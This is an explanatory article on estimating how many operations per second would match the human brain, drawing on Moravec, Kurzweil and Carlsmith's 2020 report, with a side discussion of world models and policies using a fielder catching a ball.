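# Brain-equivalent computing power and the limits of learned world models

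## What it means to compare a computer with a brain

Comparisons between computers and brains usually start by counting a brain's nerve cells, the far more numerous connections between them, and the rate at which signals cross those connections. These numbers are then converted into computer memory and operations per second, or the reverse, to estimate which machines match a brain and when such machines will be cheap. Forecasters have used conversions like this since the 1970s to predict when artificial intelligence (AI) would reach human ability. The conversions are rough and leave out much of what makes a brain useful.

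### Neurons, spikes and synapses

The brain's main signalling cells are neurons. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) describes the textbook account of how they signal. A neuron keeps a voltage across its outer membrane, and incoming signals raise or lower it. If the voltage reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open and the voltage briefly jumps, which is called a spike. The spike travels down a long fibre, the axon, to synapses, the places where the neuron meets other cells. There it can release chemicals that cross a narrow gap and shift the next cell's voltage. Some synapses push the receiving neuron towards a spike and others hold it back, and the size of this effect is the synapse's strength, or weight. Weights change with activity, and much of learning consists of these changes.

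The usual estimate for the human brain is 86 billion neurons. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced that figure to a 2009 study of four men's brains and calculated that, with so small a sample, the true average for men could lie anywhere from about 73 to 99 billion. A later study of five elderly women, using the same technique, gave an average of 67 billion, and nobody has clearly explained the gap. These differences are small enough for a comparison that aims only to be accurate within a factor of ten. The number of synapses matters more and is less certain. *The quantum mitochondrion and optimal health* gives a range of 10^14 to 10^15 (a hundred trillion to a quadrillion), with one estimate of about 7,000 for each neuron in the neocortex, the brain's outer sheet. The brain runs on about 20 watts, which is little for a machine but a large share of the body's energy.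 *The Natural Science Underlying Big History* puts the brain at 2% of the body's mass and 20 to 25% of its energy intake.

Real neurons are more complicated than this sketch. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) describes a maggot neuron that senses how far the body has stretched. It has 130 inputs and 200 outputs, and it fires faster the further the maggot stretches, so the rate of its spikes carries information that a simple on or off would lose. Estimates of the brain's computing power disagree so widely partly because it is unclear how much of this detail a computer would have to copy.

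### Artificial networks and what they cost

In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed treating each neuron as a switch that is either on or off, and showed that networks of such switches could calculate. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron of 1958 added learning. Each connection had a number, and the machine adjusted these numbers according to whether its predictions were right. Modern networks are vastly larger but have the same basic design. An artificial neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. Weights make up most of a network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. When people compare a network's size with a number of synapses, they are thinking of its weights.

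A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division on numbers stored as digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation. FLOP/s is the number of FLOPs per second. Applied to a brain, it measures how much arithmetic a computer would need to do each second to perform the same tasks, and does not imply that neurons do arithmetic. Carlsmith states explicitly that the answer assumes the computer has enough memory, and moves data fast enough, to keep its arithmetic units busy, an assumption that real computers often fail to meet.

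Training a network takes far more computation than running it once. Running it turns one input into one output, which in a plain network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training starts from random weights and runs the network repeatedly on examples, correcting the weights slightly each time. Carlsmith cites an image classifier, ResNet-152, that needs about 10^10 FLOP to label a picture and needed about 10^19 to train, a billion times more. A person learns and acts with the same brain over the same years, whereas a company can train a network once and then copy the result onto as many machines as it likes.

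### Curves drawn up to the brain

The best-known hardware forecast came from Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he started from the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because engineers had already written programs that did similar work. About a million fibres leave the retina, each signalling an edge or a movement in its own patch of the image roughly ten times a second, which makes ten million detections a second in total. Robot vision programs took about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the whole brain would take about 10^14 instructions a second.

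Moravec offered two checks on his estimate of the brain's computing power. First, if each of 100 trillion synapses stores about one byte, the brain's memory is 10^14 bytes, which fits the rule of thumb that computers have about a byte of memory for each instruction per second. Second, Deep Blue, the machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, ran at about a thirtieth of the speed estimated for the brain, which fits if Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. It is hard to give the second check much weight, because the only basis for Kasparov's one-thirtieth is the result it is meant to support.

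Moravec plotted how much computing $1,000 had bought in each year since 1900 and extended the curve, which reached his estimate of the brain's computing power in the 2020s. He used the history of AI to argue that cheap hardware would lead to intelligent machines. From 1960 to 1990, AI researchers had been stuck with computers that ran about a million instructions a second, and the field had stagnated. Then their machines began to double in power every year, and programs that recognised speech and steered vehicles began to work.

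In *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005) used the same method. He compared Moravec's figure with estimates from models of hearing and of the cerebellum, got a range of 10^14 to 10^15 calculations a second, and rounded up to 10^16 for safety. He predicted that hardware of that power would cost $1,000 by around 2020 and that the software would take about a decade longer. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, he therefore expected a computer to pass for human in conversation by 2029, and a "singularity", a profound break in human affairs, in about 2045.

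Crude estimates of the brain's computing power are adequate because, when computing grows exponentially, even large errors shift the predicted dates only slightly. Kurzweil calculated that if the brain figure were a thousand times too low, the dates would slip by only about eight years. Moravec's record shows the same thing. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalled that his estimate had risen from 10^12 operations a second in the 1970s to 10^13 in the 1980s and 10^14 in the 1990s. His target date stayed at about 2030 from the 1980s to the 1990s because computing had been getting cheaper faster than he had expected.

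The hardware part of these forecasts has held up tolerably well. In 2020 Carlsmith listed a widely used chip, the V100, at about 10^14 FLOP/s for about $10,000. That matches the speed Moravec forecast, at ten times his price, with most of the decade left, though instructions and FLOPs are not quite the same unit and a chip is not a whole computer. Kurzweil's forecast of 10^16 for $1,000 was too high by a factor of about a thousand, or eight years by his own arithmetic.

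This robustness applies only to the forecast date for the hardware, and a computer as powerful as a brain still needs software. Both forecasters knew this. AI Impacts quotes Kurzweil calling hardware capacity "necessary but not sufficient". He expected the software to come from studying the brain, since the resolution of scanners was doubling every year. AI Impacts replies that this makes software progress seem fast but doesn't estimate how many years it would take, so nobody can tell whether the software would be ready on time. Moravec's adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, held nearly the opposite view from Moravec's. He thought existing computers were already powerful enough and the field needed a few theoretical breakthroughs instead.

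The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, observed that Moravec's success stories, such as chess and speech recognition, came from fields that many researchers had avoided because progress there looked limited by processor speed. Those researchers had chosen problems that seemed limited by how much a program knew, and there was no particular reason for progress on those problems to follow the price of chips. Moravec granted that human intuition needs "Terabytes of accumulated knowledge" as well as processing power, but still thought computer power was "the pacing factor for AI".

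Machine learning has since made this dispute less clear-cut. Carlsmith notes that training turns computation and data into software that nobody would know how to write by hand. More hardware therefore does help produce the missing software, but the relevant amount is the total computation used in training, which can be a billion times what a single use takes, and training also needs data. We therefore can't predict when a brain-equivalent system could be trained, or where its data would come from, just from the date when hardware becomes powerful enough to run one.

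### Catching a ball

It also leaves out how a system turns what it knows into action. For example, a fielder has a few seconds to get under a ball hit high into the outfield. *Embodied Cognition is Not What you Think it is* describes the classic explanation of how people do this. The fielder sees the ball's initial speed, angle and direction, uses an internal simulation of how thrown objects move to predict where it will land, then runs there and waits.

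The internal simulation is a world model, a learned predictor of what happens next. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes it as a function that takes the present state and an action and returns a predicted next state and a predicted reward. Feeding each predicted state back in with another action produces an imagined sequence, called a rollout, without anyone moving. Model-based planning means comparing the predicted consequences of different actions, here different ways of running, and choosing the best action. The model need not be a full copy of reality, so a fielder's model can leave out the crowd and the colour of the grass.

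A fielder can also catch the ball without predicting where it will land. Consider first a fielder who is already standing in the right place, with no air resistance. If the ball stays up for a time T and travels horizontally at speed v, then at time t its height is ½·g·t·(T − t), where g is the acceleration of gravity, and its horizontal distance from the fielder is v·(T − t). Dividing the height by the distance gives the tangent of the angle at which the fielder looks up, g·t/(2v), which increases at a constant rate. If the tangent increases at a growing rate, the ball is going over the fielder's head and the fielder needs to run back. If the rate falls, the ball will drop short and the fielder needs to run forward. By running so as to keep the rate constant, the fielder will arrive where the ball comes down without knowing g, v or T.

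That rule is a policy, which maps what an agent observes to what it does. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) formally defines a policy as a function that takes the task and the history of observations and actions so far, and returns a probability for each possible next action. A policy can be a one-line rule, as here, or a network with billions of parameters. Policies and world models are less distinct than the ball example suggests because, as Zhu points out, a good policy often has to capture implicitly some of how the environment works. The fielder's rule works because balls fly in parabolas, even though the fielder never calculates the path.

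According to *The predictive outfielder*, the prevailing view is that visual information is enough and fielders follow rules of this kind. The paper argues that these rules have a weakness, because nerves and muscles take time to respond and a rule that only corrects the present error cannot anticipate where things will be once the legs have moved. But *What's my model inside of?* (2024) argues that prediction needs more accurate measurements of a tiny, distant ball than anyone can easily make. Engineers have used both approaches. *Agile Catching with Whole-Body MPC and Blackbox Policy Learning* (2023) reviews ball-catching robots that solve for the catching point, the arm's posture and its path in one optimisation, and others that learn parts of the job from human demonstrations.

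### Enough operations, enough data, enough time

"Is this computer as powerful as a brain?" runs together three questions, which do not even share a unit.

One question is whether the machine can perform enough operations per second to do what a brain does, assuming it has the right program. Moravec and Kurzweil estimated brain-equivalent computing power to address this question, and Carlsmith's report set out to answer it.

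Another question is whether the machine can learn the task from the data it can get. The relevant measures are examples, hours of experience and total training computation. For many skills, people seem to be far more sample efficient than machines, meaning that they need less data to learn, but the comparison depends on what counts as the brain's training. Quanta Magazine, discussing the energy that brains and networks use, points out that it could be one person's lifetime of learning or hundreds of millions of years of evolution. Evolution may have given the fielder much knowledge about moving objects before the first game of catch. The knowledge a learner has before it starts a task is called its prior, and a machine's prior comes from its designers and earlier training.

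The comparison also depends on whether the machine can do the task in time. The relevant measure is latency, the delay in seconds between an observation and the action based on it. Moravec estimated that finding objects in a cluttered bin takes 10,000 million instructions a second, based on existing programs that could do it in about an hour on computers a thousand times slower. Those programs used the right method and got the right answer, but too slowly for a robot on an assembly line. Even a high rate of operations doesn't guarantee a quick reply, because a computer can reach that rate by working on many things in parallel while each answer still takes a long chain of steps.

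A designer can often trade one of these resources for another. Planning with a world model requires computation at the moment of decision, so a planner that looks further ahead usually takes longer to act. A policy moves most of that computation into training. It may need an enormous amount of practice, but it can then act after a single pass through the network. The fielder's rule needs little of any of these resources, but it only works for catching balls.

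## Estimating the brain's operations per second

Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report is still the standard reference on how much computation would match a human brain. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, wrote it for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) after talking to more than 30 experts, most of them neuroscientists. He tried to estimate how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to do any cognitive task the brain can, given the right software.

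An amount of computing power can be enough to match the brain without being the minimum required. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith, 2020), a shorter summary, compares the job to planning a brick bridge when there is one old bridge across the river to study. If the old bridge is made of 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 is enough, but a better architect might manage with half that. If the old bridge is steel, you can still try to work out how many bricks would do the same job. But you can't say how many bricks the steel bridge is equivalent to until you specify in what respect the bricks have to match the steel. Similarly, the claim that the brain "runs at 10^15 FLOP/s" has no clear meaning until you specify in what respect the computation has to match the brain.

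### Counting spikes at synapses

Carlsmith puts most weight on what he calls the mechanistic method, which estimates the computing power needed to model the brain's parts in just enough detail for the model to do what the brain does. Choosing that level of detail is the hard part, and he does it by considering only the signals that cells send one another. Chemistry inside a neuron that never changes what the neuron sends to other cells can't affect how the brain performs a task, so a model that gets every cell's signals right can leave it out.

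Most of those signals are spikes arriving at synapses, so the calculation starts there:

10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 spike per second = 10^13 to 10^15 spikes at synapses per second

10^13 to 10^15 spikes per second × 1 to 100 FLOP per spike = 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s

Nobody knows the synapse count to better than a factor of ten, and the firing rate is no easier to measure. Neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, and several older estimates used 100 as the average. But electrodes tend to pick up the more active neurons. By one estimate, more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex fire so rarely that ordinary recordings may miss them.

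The average firing rate can be estimated better from the brain's energy use. In 2003 Peter Lennie calculated the energy each spike uses and concluded that neurons in the cortex can sustain an average of about 0.16 spikes per second. Even when he chose every parameter to underestimate the energy per spike, he got only 0.94. Sustaining 1.8 spikes per neuron per second would take more energy than the whole brain normally consumes, and 13 would take more than the whole body consumes. Carlsmith therefore uses 0.1 to 1, which alone makes his estimate a hundred to a thousand times lower than one that assumes 100.

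The number of FLOP per spike is the least certain of the three factors. In the simplest model, each spike adds the synapse's weight to the receiving neuron's voltage, which takes one FLOP. This requires no multiplication, because a spike either happens or doesn't. The addition can also be low-precision. Estimates of how much information a synapse's strength can hold range from a fraction of a bit to about five bits, whereas a standard FLOP uses 32-bit numbers.

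Real synapses are more complicated than this. The channels that a spike opens take time to close, so the effect on the next cell changes over time, and the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allowed 40 FLOP to model this. Synapses are also unreliable, and a spike often releases no transmitter at all. A computer can imitate simple randomness with little computation, but the neuroscientist Erik De Schutter thought the brain might be manipulating it in complicated ways. Carlsmith rounds up to 100 FLOP to leave a margin. The figure of 100 has no specific biological basis, and he says that his low and high values are "neither principled nor fully independent".

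At least nine earlier authors, from Ralph Merkle in 1989 to Max Tegmark in 2017, did much the same multiplication and got between 10^12 and 10^17 operations a second. Their estimates differ mainly because they used different synapse counts and firing rates. Since they share a method, the estimates don't independently confirm each other, and a flaw in the method would make all of them wrong.

The calculation also implicitly assumes that a synapse needs no computation while no spike is arriving, which matters at least as much as the three factors. Many brain simulations instead update every synapse at every time step, often once a millisecond, whether or not anything has happened there. With 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, a thousand updates per synapse each second makes 10^17 to 10^18 updates a second. Even at one FLOP per update, the lowest total equals the top of Carlsmith's range. He regards the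 idle updates as an engineering problem that better hardware and software can avoid, and at least one large simulation, which IBM researchers described in 2009, already skipped them.

### How complicated is one neuron?

The model also has to compute when each neuron fires. The brain has about 10^11 neurons, thousands of times fewer than synapses, but a neuron model usually has to run at every time step, and time steps occur a thousand or more times as often as spikes. This cancels the savings from having fewer neurons. The number of operations then depends on which neuron model is used.

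| Model of a neuron | Cost for one neuron | Cost for 10^11 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Simple function from artificial networks (ReLU) | 1 FLOP per 10 ms | 10^13 FLOP/s |
| Izhikevich's two-equation spiking model | 13 FLOP per ms | about 10^15 FLOP/s |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model, which tracks currents through the membrane | 120 FLOP per 0.1 ms | about 10^17 FLOP/s |
| Deep network fitted to a detailed model of a cortical neuron | about 2 × 10^7 FLOP per ms | about 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s |
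| A detailed model of that type of neuron | perhaps 10^10 FLOP per ms | perhaps 10^24 FLOP/s |

Carlsmith takes the Izhikevich model as a reasonable default because it reproduces the main known firing patterns with very little arithmetic. He uses the Hodgkin–Huxley model for his high-end estimate, though he thinks it is probably more detailed than necessary. With these models, the computation needed for firing stays within the same range of 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second.

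The three models that need the least computation treat a neuron as a single point. Real neurons collect their inputs on dendrites, which branch out from the cell body and can produce their own spikes. In one set of recordings from living animals, dendrites spiked five to ten times as often as the cell body. If every branch does some processing, a neuron might be more like a network of artificial neurons than a single one.

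Dario Amodei, who advised Open Philanthropy at the time and later co-founded Anthropic, argued that computation in a neuron's branches needn't add many operations. A point neuron with 1,000 inputs needs 1,000 additions and, say, 10 FLOP for its nonlinear function, or 1,010 FLOP in total. If those inputs are split evenly among ten branches, and each branch adds up its own inputs and applies its own function, each branch needs 110 FLOP. The cell body needs another 20 to add the ten results and apply its function, which brings the total to 1,120 FLOP, only 11% more. A tree can't have more branching points than inputs, so even the most elaborate tree would need about 11 times as many FLOP as the point neuron.

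Carlsmith points out a flaw in this argument. It includes operations for every input at every time step, whereas his own budget includes them only for inputs where a spike arrives. With 1,000 inputs that each fire once a second, his budget comes to an average of one addition per millisecond. If a computer also had to evaluate 100 branches every millisecond, the total would rise a hundredfold or more. Either the branches need evaluating only when they receive input, or dendrites add substantially to the computation required.

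In 2020, David Beniaguev and colleagues produced the best evidence that simulating a single neuron takes a lot of computation. They started with a detailed computer model of a pyramidal cell, a large neuron in layer 5 of the cortex. They fed it random inputs and trained artificial networks to predict its voltage and its spikes to the millisecond. This took a network with seven layers of 128 channels each. NMDA receptors caused most of the difficulty. When the researchers removed them from the cell model, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough.

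The first layer of the seven-layer network performs 1,278 × 35 × 128, or 5.7 million, multiply-and-add steps for each millisecond of activity, and the other six layers bring the total to nearly 10 million. If each step counts as two FLOP, simulating one cell takes about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. Simulating 10^11 neurons would take about 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, which is 20,000 times the top of Carlsmith's range.

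The result of that last multiplication may be too high. More than half of the brain's neurons are granule cells in the cerebellum, which are small and have comparatively few synapses, and nobody has shown that modeling each one requires a seven-layer network. But counting only the roughly 16 billion neurons in the cortex still gives about 3 × 10^20 operations per second, which is above the low estimates.

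A better reason for doubt is that Beniaguev's team measured how hard the cell is to predict, which may differ from how much useful computing it does. For example, forecasters need a supercomputer to predict a hurricane, even though a hurricane can't do the supercomputer's work. The team also demanded very precise predictions, and called the size of its network an upper bound that a more thorough search might lower. It proposed a good test, which is to teach a living pyramidal neuron to do something that a seven-layer network can do, such as telling handwritten digits apart. Success would be strong evidence that a single neuron is as powerful as such a network. Paul Christiano, another of Open Philanthropy's advisers, was very sceptical that this would work.

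Other researchers have reproduced the output of detailed neuron models with much less computation. In 2003 Panayiota Poirazi and colleagues found that a two-layer network accounted for 94% of the variation in a pyramidal cell model's output, and a one-layer network for 82%. Whether that is accurate enough depends partly on whether brains use the exact timing of spikes or only their average rate, which neuroscientists still argue about. Timing clearly matters in some places, such as an owl's hearing system, where neurons respond to differences of less than ten microseconds. But when Eugene Izhikevich and Gerald Edelman changed one spike out of millions in a large simulated network, its whole firing pattern reorganised within half a second. Real brains keep working despite many stray spikes, so they can't depend on exact timing everywhere.

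### Learning and slower signals

The estimates so far assume fixed synaptic weights, but a brain changes its weights as it learns. Nobody knows what rule it follows, so Carlsmith estimated how much computation several candidates would require. Under a Hebbian rule, a synapse grows stronger or weaker depending on the recent activity of the two neurons it joins, which takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per change. Gradient descent, the usual way of training artificial networks, works out how each weight contributed to an error, which takes about as much computation again as running the network. A more elaborate model by Marcus Benna and Stefano Fusi gives each synapse several hidden variables that change at different speeds, so that new memories don't overwrite old ones. That might multiply the computation required by 2 to 30. Some learning methods would need vastly more, but Carlsmith found nobody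 who thinks the brain uses them.

The brain's energy use also suggests that learning takes fairly little computation. By Lennie's figures, ordinary signalling takes more than half of the cortex's energy, so if arithmetic is roughly proportional to energy use, learning can't much more than double the total number of operations. That assumption is very uncertain, because simulating molecules can take enormous amounts of arithmetic even when the molecules use hardly any energy.

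Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 FLOP per spike for learning, which doesn't change his overall range, but he calls this allowance one of the largest uncertainties in the estimate. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording suggested to him that the brain may also learn by adjusting its ion channels, the pores in a neuron's membrane that let charged atoms through. There are many more channels than synapses, so an estimate based on the number of synapses could start from the wrong count.

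Neurons also influence one another outside ordinary synapses. For example, they release neuropeptides, molecules that drift through the fluid between cells, but a neuron may need about 400 spikes to release a single packet of them. Glia, the brain's other main cells, also seem to do some processing. There is about one glial cell for every neuron, rather than the ten that scientists long believed, and a non-neuronal cell uses only about 3% as much energy as a neuron. Carlsmith adds nothing to his range for any of these signals because he considers them slower, rarer or less precisely aimed than spikes.

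Carlsmith's case is weakest for gap junctions, which are direct electrical connections between cells. They pass signals in a fraction of a millisecond, so a simulation may have to update them at every time step. If ordinary synapses receive about one spike a second and the simulation runs a thousand steps a second, each gap junction would be updated about a thousand times as often as a synapse. Gap junctions would then have to be a thousand times rarer than synapses to keep them from taking up most of the computation. He leaves them out mainly because the experts seemed to think them unimportant.

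### Why the true need may be lower

Synapses and spikes might also be the wrong things to count. The V100, a 2020-era chip, performs about 10^14 FLOP/s. It has 2 × 10^10 transistors and a clock that ticks about 10^9 times a second. An investigator who applied the mechanistic method to it without knowing how chips work might count one FLOP per transistor per tick and get 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times too high. The investigator would be counting transistors instead of the operations they perform together, and a single 8-bit multiplication can occupy about 3,000 transistors.

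Recordings from local networks of thousands of neurons suggest that their activity often varies along only ten or so independent dimensions, so a program might be able to track ten quantities instead of every cell. Neurons are also noisy, and the brain may use many of them to hold a value that a digital computer can store once. The brain's parts are slow and unreliable and have to fit inside a skull, and its design evolved through changes to earlier brains rather than from scratch. Carlsmith finds these arguments for a lower number more convincing than the arguments for a higher one.

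Leaving out regions of the brain may lower the estimate less than their neuron counts suggest. The cerebellum has about 80% of the brain's neurons, and a few people born without one have only mild intellectual impairments. But it makes up only about a tenth of the brain's mass and uses less than a tenth of its energy. People who lack a cerebellum also often have trouble with movement, so a computer that had to match everything the brain does, including calligraphy and neurosurgery, would probably have to do the cerebellum's work as well.

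The comparison with a chip can also count against the low estimates. If you don't know how a system works, you may leave something essential out of your model, and no amount of computing power will make that model behave properly. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Kording applied standard neuroscience techniques to a simulated 6502, a simple microprocessor from the 1970s. Although they could observe and alter every part of it, the techniques did not reveal how it processed information.

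The nematode worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Yet when Carlsmith was writing, no simulation behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations, and a shortage of FLOP/s wasn't the main reason. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes newer models that reproduce particular behaviours of the worm. These models are still well short of simulating the whole worm.

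### Scaling up from the eye and the visual cortex

The functional method avoids some of these arguments by starting with a part of the brain whose job a computer already does and scaling up from there. Moravec's estimate from the retina is the classic example. But the retina does more than detect the edges and movements he allowed for. It can also anticipate where a moving object is heading, register that an expected flash has failed to appear, and adapt to light levels that vary about a billionfold over a day.

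More recent models try to predict the spikes that leave the retina along the optic nerve. In 2019, Niru Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained a three-layer network on recordings from salamander retinas. Its predictions correlated with the real responses at more than 0.7, close to the retina's reliability of 0.8. Eleanor Batty and colleagues had trained a similar model on primate cells in 2017, and it captured about 80% of the explainable variation. Carlsmith roughly estimates that the salamander network needs 10^7 FLOP/s per nerve fibre and the primate one 10^8. A retina with a million fibres would then need 10^13 or 10^14 FLOP/s, compared with Moravec's estimate of 10^9.

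Scaling these estimates up to the whole brain widens the gap further. The brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina but 100,000 to a million times as many synapses, and there is no agreed reason to prefer either ratio. Multiplying by these ratios gives 10^12 to 10^15 operations per second from Moravec's figure, and 10^16 to 10^20 from the newer networks.

This method can give any answer between 10^12 and 10^20 operations per second, so it doesn't narrow the estimate much. Carlsmith suspects that the newer networks use more computation than necessary, since nobody has yet looked hard for the smallest network that would work. He also finds it surprising that the functions Moravec left out would need 10,000 to 100,000 times as much computation as the ones Moravec included. But the retina changes less with experience than the rest of the brain does, so even an accurate retina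 model might underestimate the brain's computation.

Image classifiers offer another starting point. EfficientNet-B2, a network that matches people fairly well on a standard test with 1,000 categories, uses about 10^9 FLOP per picture. People can recognise about ten pictures a second, and at that speed the network needs 10^10 FLOP/s. Carlsmith's middle estimate treats this as the work of 1% of the visual cortex, or 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain's neurons. He then multiplies by 100, because people know many more categories and cope better with unfamiliar scenes:

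10^10 FLOP/s × 100 ÷ (0.0001 to 0.001) = 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s

Other guesses about the two unknowns give results between 10^13 and 3 × 10^17, which fits the mechanistic range, though the fit is less impressive given how the inputs were chosen. For his high estimate, Carlsmith multiplied by 1,000 instead of 100, and he admits that he "just pulled this number out of thin air".

The share of the cortex is also hard to estimate. In mice, the neurons that represent images also represent the animal's movements, so there may be no separate portion of the visual cortex that does what a classifier does. Carlsmith compares the problem to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. Giving a very low answer, such as "surely at least a millionth", doesn't make that question sensible. He treats the result only as weak evidence that the mechanistic range isn't much too low.

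### What energy and communication can add

Physics offers something that looks like a ceiling. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least k·T·ln 2 of energy into the surroundings, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. Erasing a bit reduces the number of states the computer could be in. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't allow total disorder to fall, so disorder has to increase somewhere else, and that costs energy. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, the minimum is:

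1.38 × 10^-23 × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10^-21 joules per bit

The brain uses about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, so it can erase at most:

20 ÷ (3 × 10^-21) ≈ 7 × 10^21 bits per second

An ordinary 8-bit FLOP takes two 8-bit numbers and returns one, so it erases at least 8 bits. An ideal computer running on the brain's power could therefore perform about 10^21 such FLOP/s. Current digital multiplier designs erase around 500 bits per 8-bit multiplication, which would lower the limit to about 10^19 FLOP/s.

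Landauer's principle limits only the erasure of information. In theory, a computer can do almost any calculation while erasing very little, by keeping enough information to run each step backwards. The argument that 10^21 FLOP/s is enough to match a brain therefore also assumes that the brain doesn't compute this way.

That seems very likely, because a single spike in the cortex releases more than 10^10 times Landauer's minimum energy to send what may be a single bit. Carlsmith also reports an argument from ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy. The brain's power would allow it to use at most about 2 × 10^20 ATP molecules a second, and Christiano was very confident that it needs at least ten of them to do anything as useful as a FLOP. That puts the requirement below 2 × 10^19 FLOPs a second. Carlsmith points out that this argument depends on how much energy neurons waste, and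 hardly at all on Landauer's principle.

The communication method estimates the brain's computing power from how much information moves around it. AI Impacts used a measure called traversed edges per second, or TEPS, which comes from a test of how fast a computer can search a large random network of points and links. If neurons are the points, synapses are the links, and each spike that crosses a synapse counts as one traversal, the brain runs at about 2 × 10^13 to 6 × 10^14 TEPS. Eight leading supercomputers had about 500 to 600 FLOP/s for every TEPS. If the brain had the same ratio, it would perform 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

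The TEPS estimate is not fully independent of the mechanistic method, because both start from the number of spikes crossing synapses each second. AI Impacts multiplies that number by 500 to 600, the ratio of FLOP/s to TEPS in supercomputers, while Carlsmith multiplies it by 1 to 100, based on how synapses seem to work. Borrowing the supercomputer ratio makes some sense, since extra processing power is of little use to a brain or a computer if communication can't keep it busy. But the ratio has changed over the history of computing, so it can hardly be a constant that applies to every computing system. Christiano compared the brain's internal communication with that of a single V100 and got a lower estimate of 10^14 FLOP/s or less.

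### Copying a brain instead of matching it

Estimates far above 10^17 operations per second are often for whole brain emulation, which aims to reproduce the brain's internal processes. This is more ambitious than Carlsmith's goal of a computer that performs tasks as well as a brain does, by any means. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish simulation, which matches a system's outputs, from emulation, which does so by reproducing the same internal causes, down to some chosen level of biological detail. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It may imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably invent one. An emulation of the writer's brain would recall the memory or report that it had none.

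The computing power needed to emulate a brain depends almost entirely on the level of detail. Carlsmith reports estimates that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom made in 2008 for several levels. Modelling whole populations of neurons would take 10^15 FLOP/s, and modelling a network of individual spiking neurons would take 10^18. Including the cells' metabolites, the small molecules they make and use, raises the estimate to 10^25, and including the random behaviour of single molecules raises it to 10^43. Henry Markram, the founder of the Blue Brain Project, later estimated that a real-time molecular simulation would take about 4 × 10^29 FLOP/s.

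Uncertainty about the size of the brain explains almost none of this spread. Even Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for spiking neurons is ten times the top of Carlsmith's range, although he also counts neurons and spikes, because they count operations for every synapse at every time step. In an informal poll at a workshop on brain emulation, participants mostly expected the necessary level of detail to lie between spiking neurons and metabolites, or between 10^18 and 10^25 FLOP/s. The participants were not a random sample of neuroscientists.

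Zanichelli and colleagues still list how much detail a brain simulation needs as a central unresolved question. Processing power has become less of an obstacle, and they name memory and the links between chips as the main hardware bottlenecks for simulating mammal-sized brains. Research groups have already used large clusters of graphics chips to simulate networks of simplified neurons approaching the scale of the human brain.

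Billions of simulated neurons will behave like a person's brain only if their settings are right, and the measurements needed to find those settings don't exist. No one has yet recorded the individual spikes of more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once.

### Carlsmith's verdict and the people who disagree

Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, and he gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is required. These are his personal degrees of belief about how much computing power is enough. Even if 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, the four methods don't rule out that a thousandth of that would also be enough. Christiano suspected that the brain performs at least some tasks about as efficiently as possible while using most of its resources. If he is right, the minimum can't be very far below what the brain uses, but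 Carlsmith didn't investigate the claim.

Neuroscientists disagree about the number and about how to estimate it. Anthony Zador thought that something like an integrate-and-fire neuron, which adds up its inputs until they reach a threshold, captures what matters. Stephen Larson, who works on simulating the worm C. elegans, thought such simple neurons were unlikely to be enough and preferred to plan for the most demanding estimates while the question is open. De Schutter objected that evolution works by adding complexity, and that many of the field's usual simplifications have no solid scientific basis. Eve Marder, who studies the small circuits that control a crab's stomach, pointed out that fast and slow processes in the nervous system constantly affect each other. It is therefore risky to leave a process out of the estimate just because it is slow. Jonas thought dendrites alone could raise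 the estimate by a factor of 10 to 100,000, and suspected that researchers are too quick to believe that the brain does whatever is currently popular in machine learning.

Much of this is a disagreement about the burden of proof. Researchers who start from simple models want evidence that a detail matters before they add it, while those who start from the biology want evidence that it can safely be left out. Experiments can rarely provide either kind of evidence. Nobody can record all the inputs to a single neuron in a living animal, and nobody knows what task most circuits perform, so researchers can't check whether a simplified version still performs it.

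Carlsmith replies that being unable to rule out a high number is no reason to expect one. That seems right, but the low numbers still need good evidence of their own, and much of his evidence is expert opinion. He concedes that the people who agreed to talk to him were probably more sympathetic to low estimates than the field as a whole.

The disagreement affects whether existing supercomputers are fast enough to match the brain. In 2020 the Fugaku supercomputer, which cost about $1 billion, ran at 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, four times the top of the mechanistic range. But if every neuron needs a seven-layer network, Fugaku fell short by a factor of 5,000.

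## Comparing synapses with parameters and chips with brains

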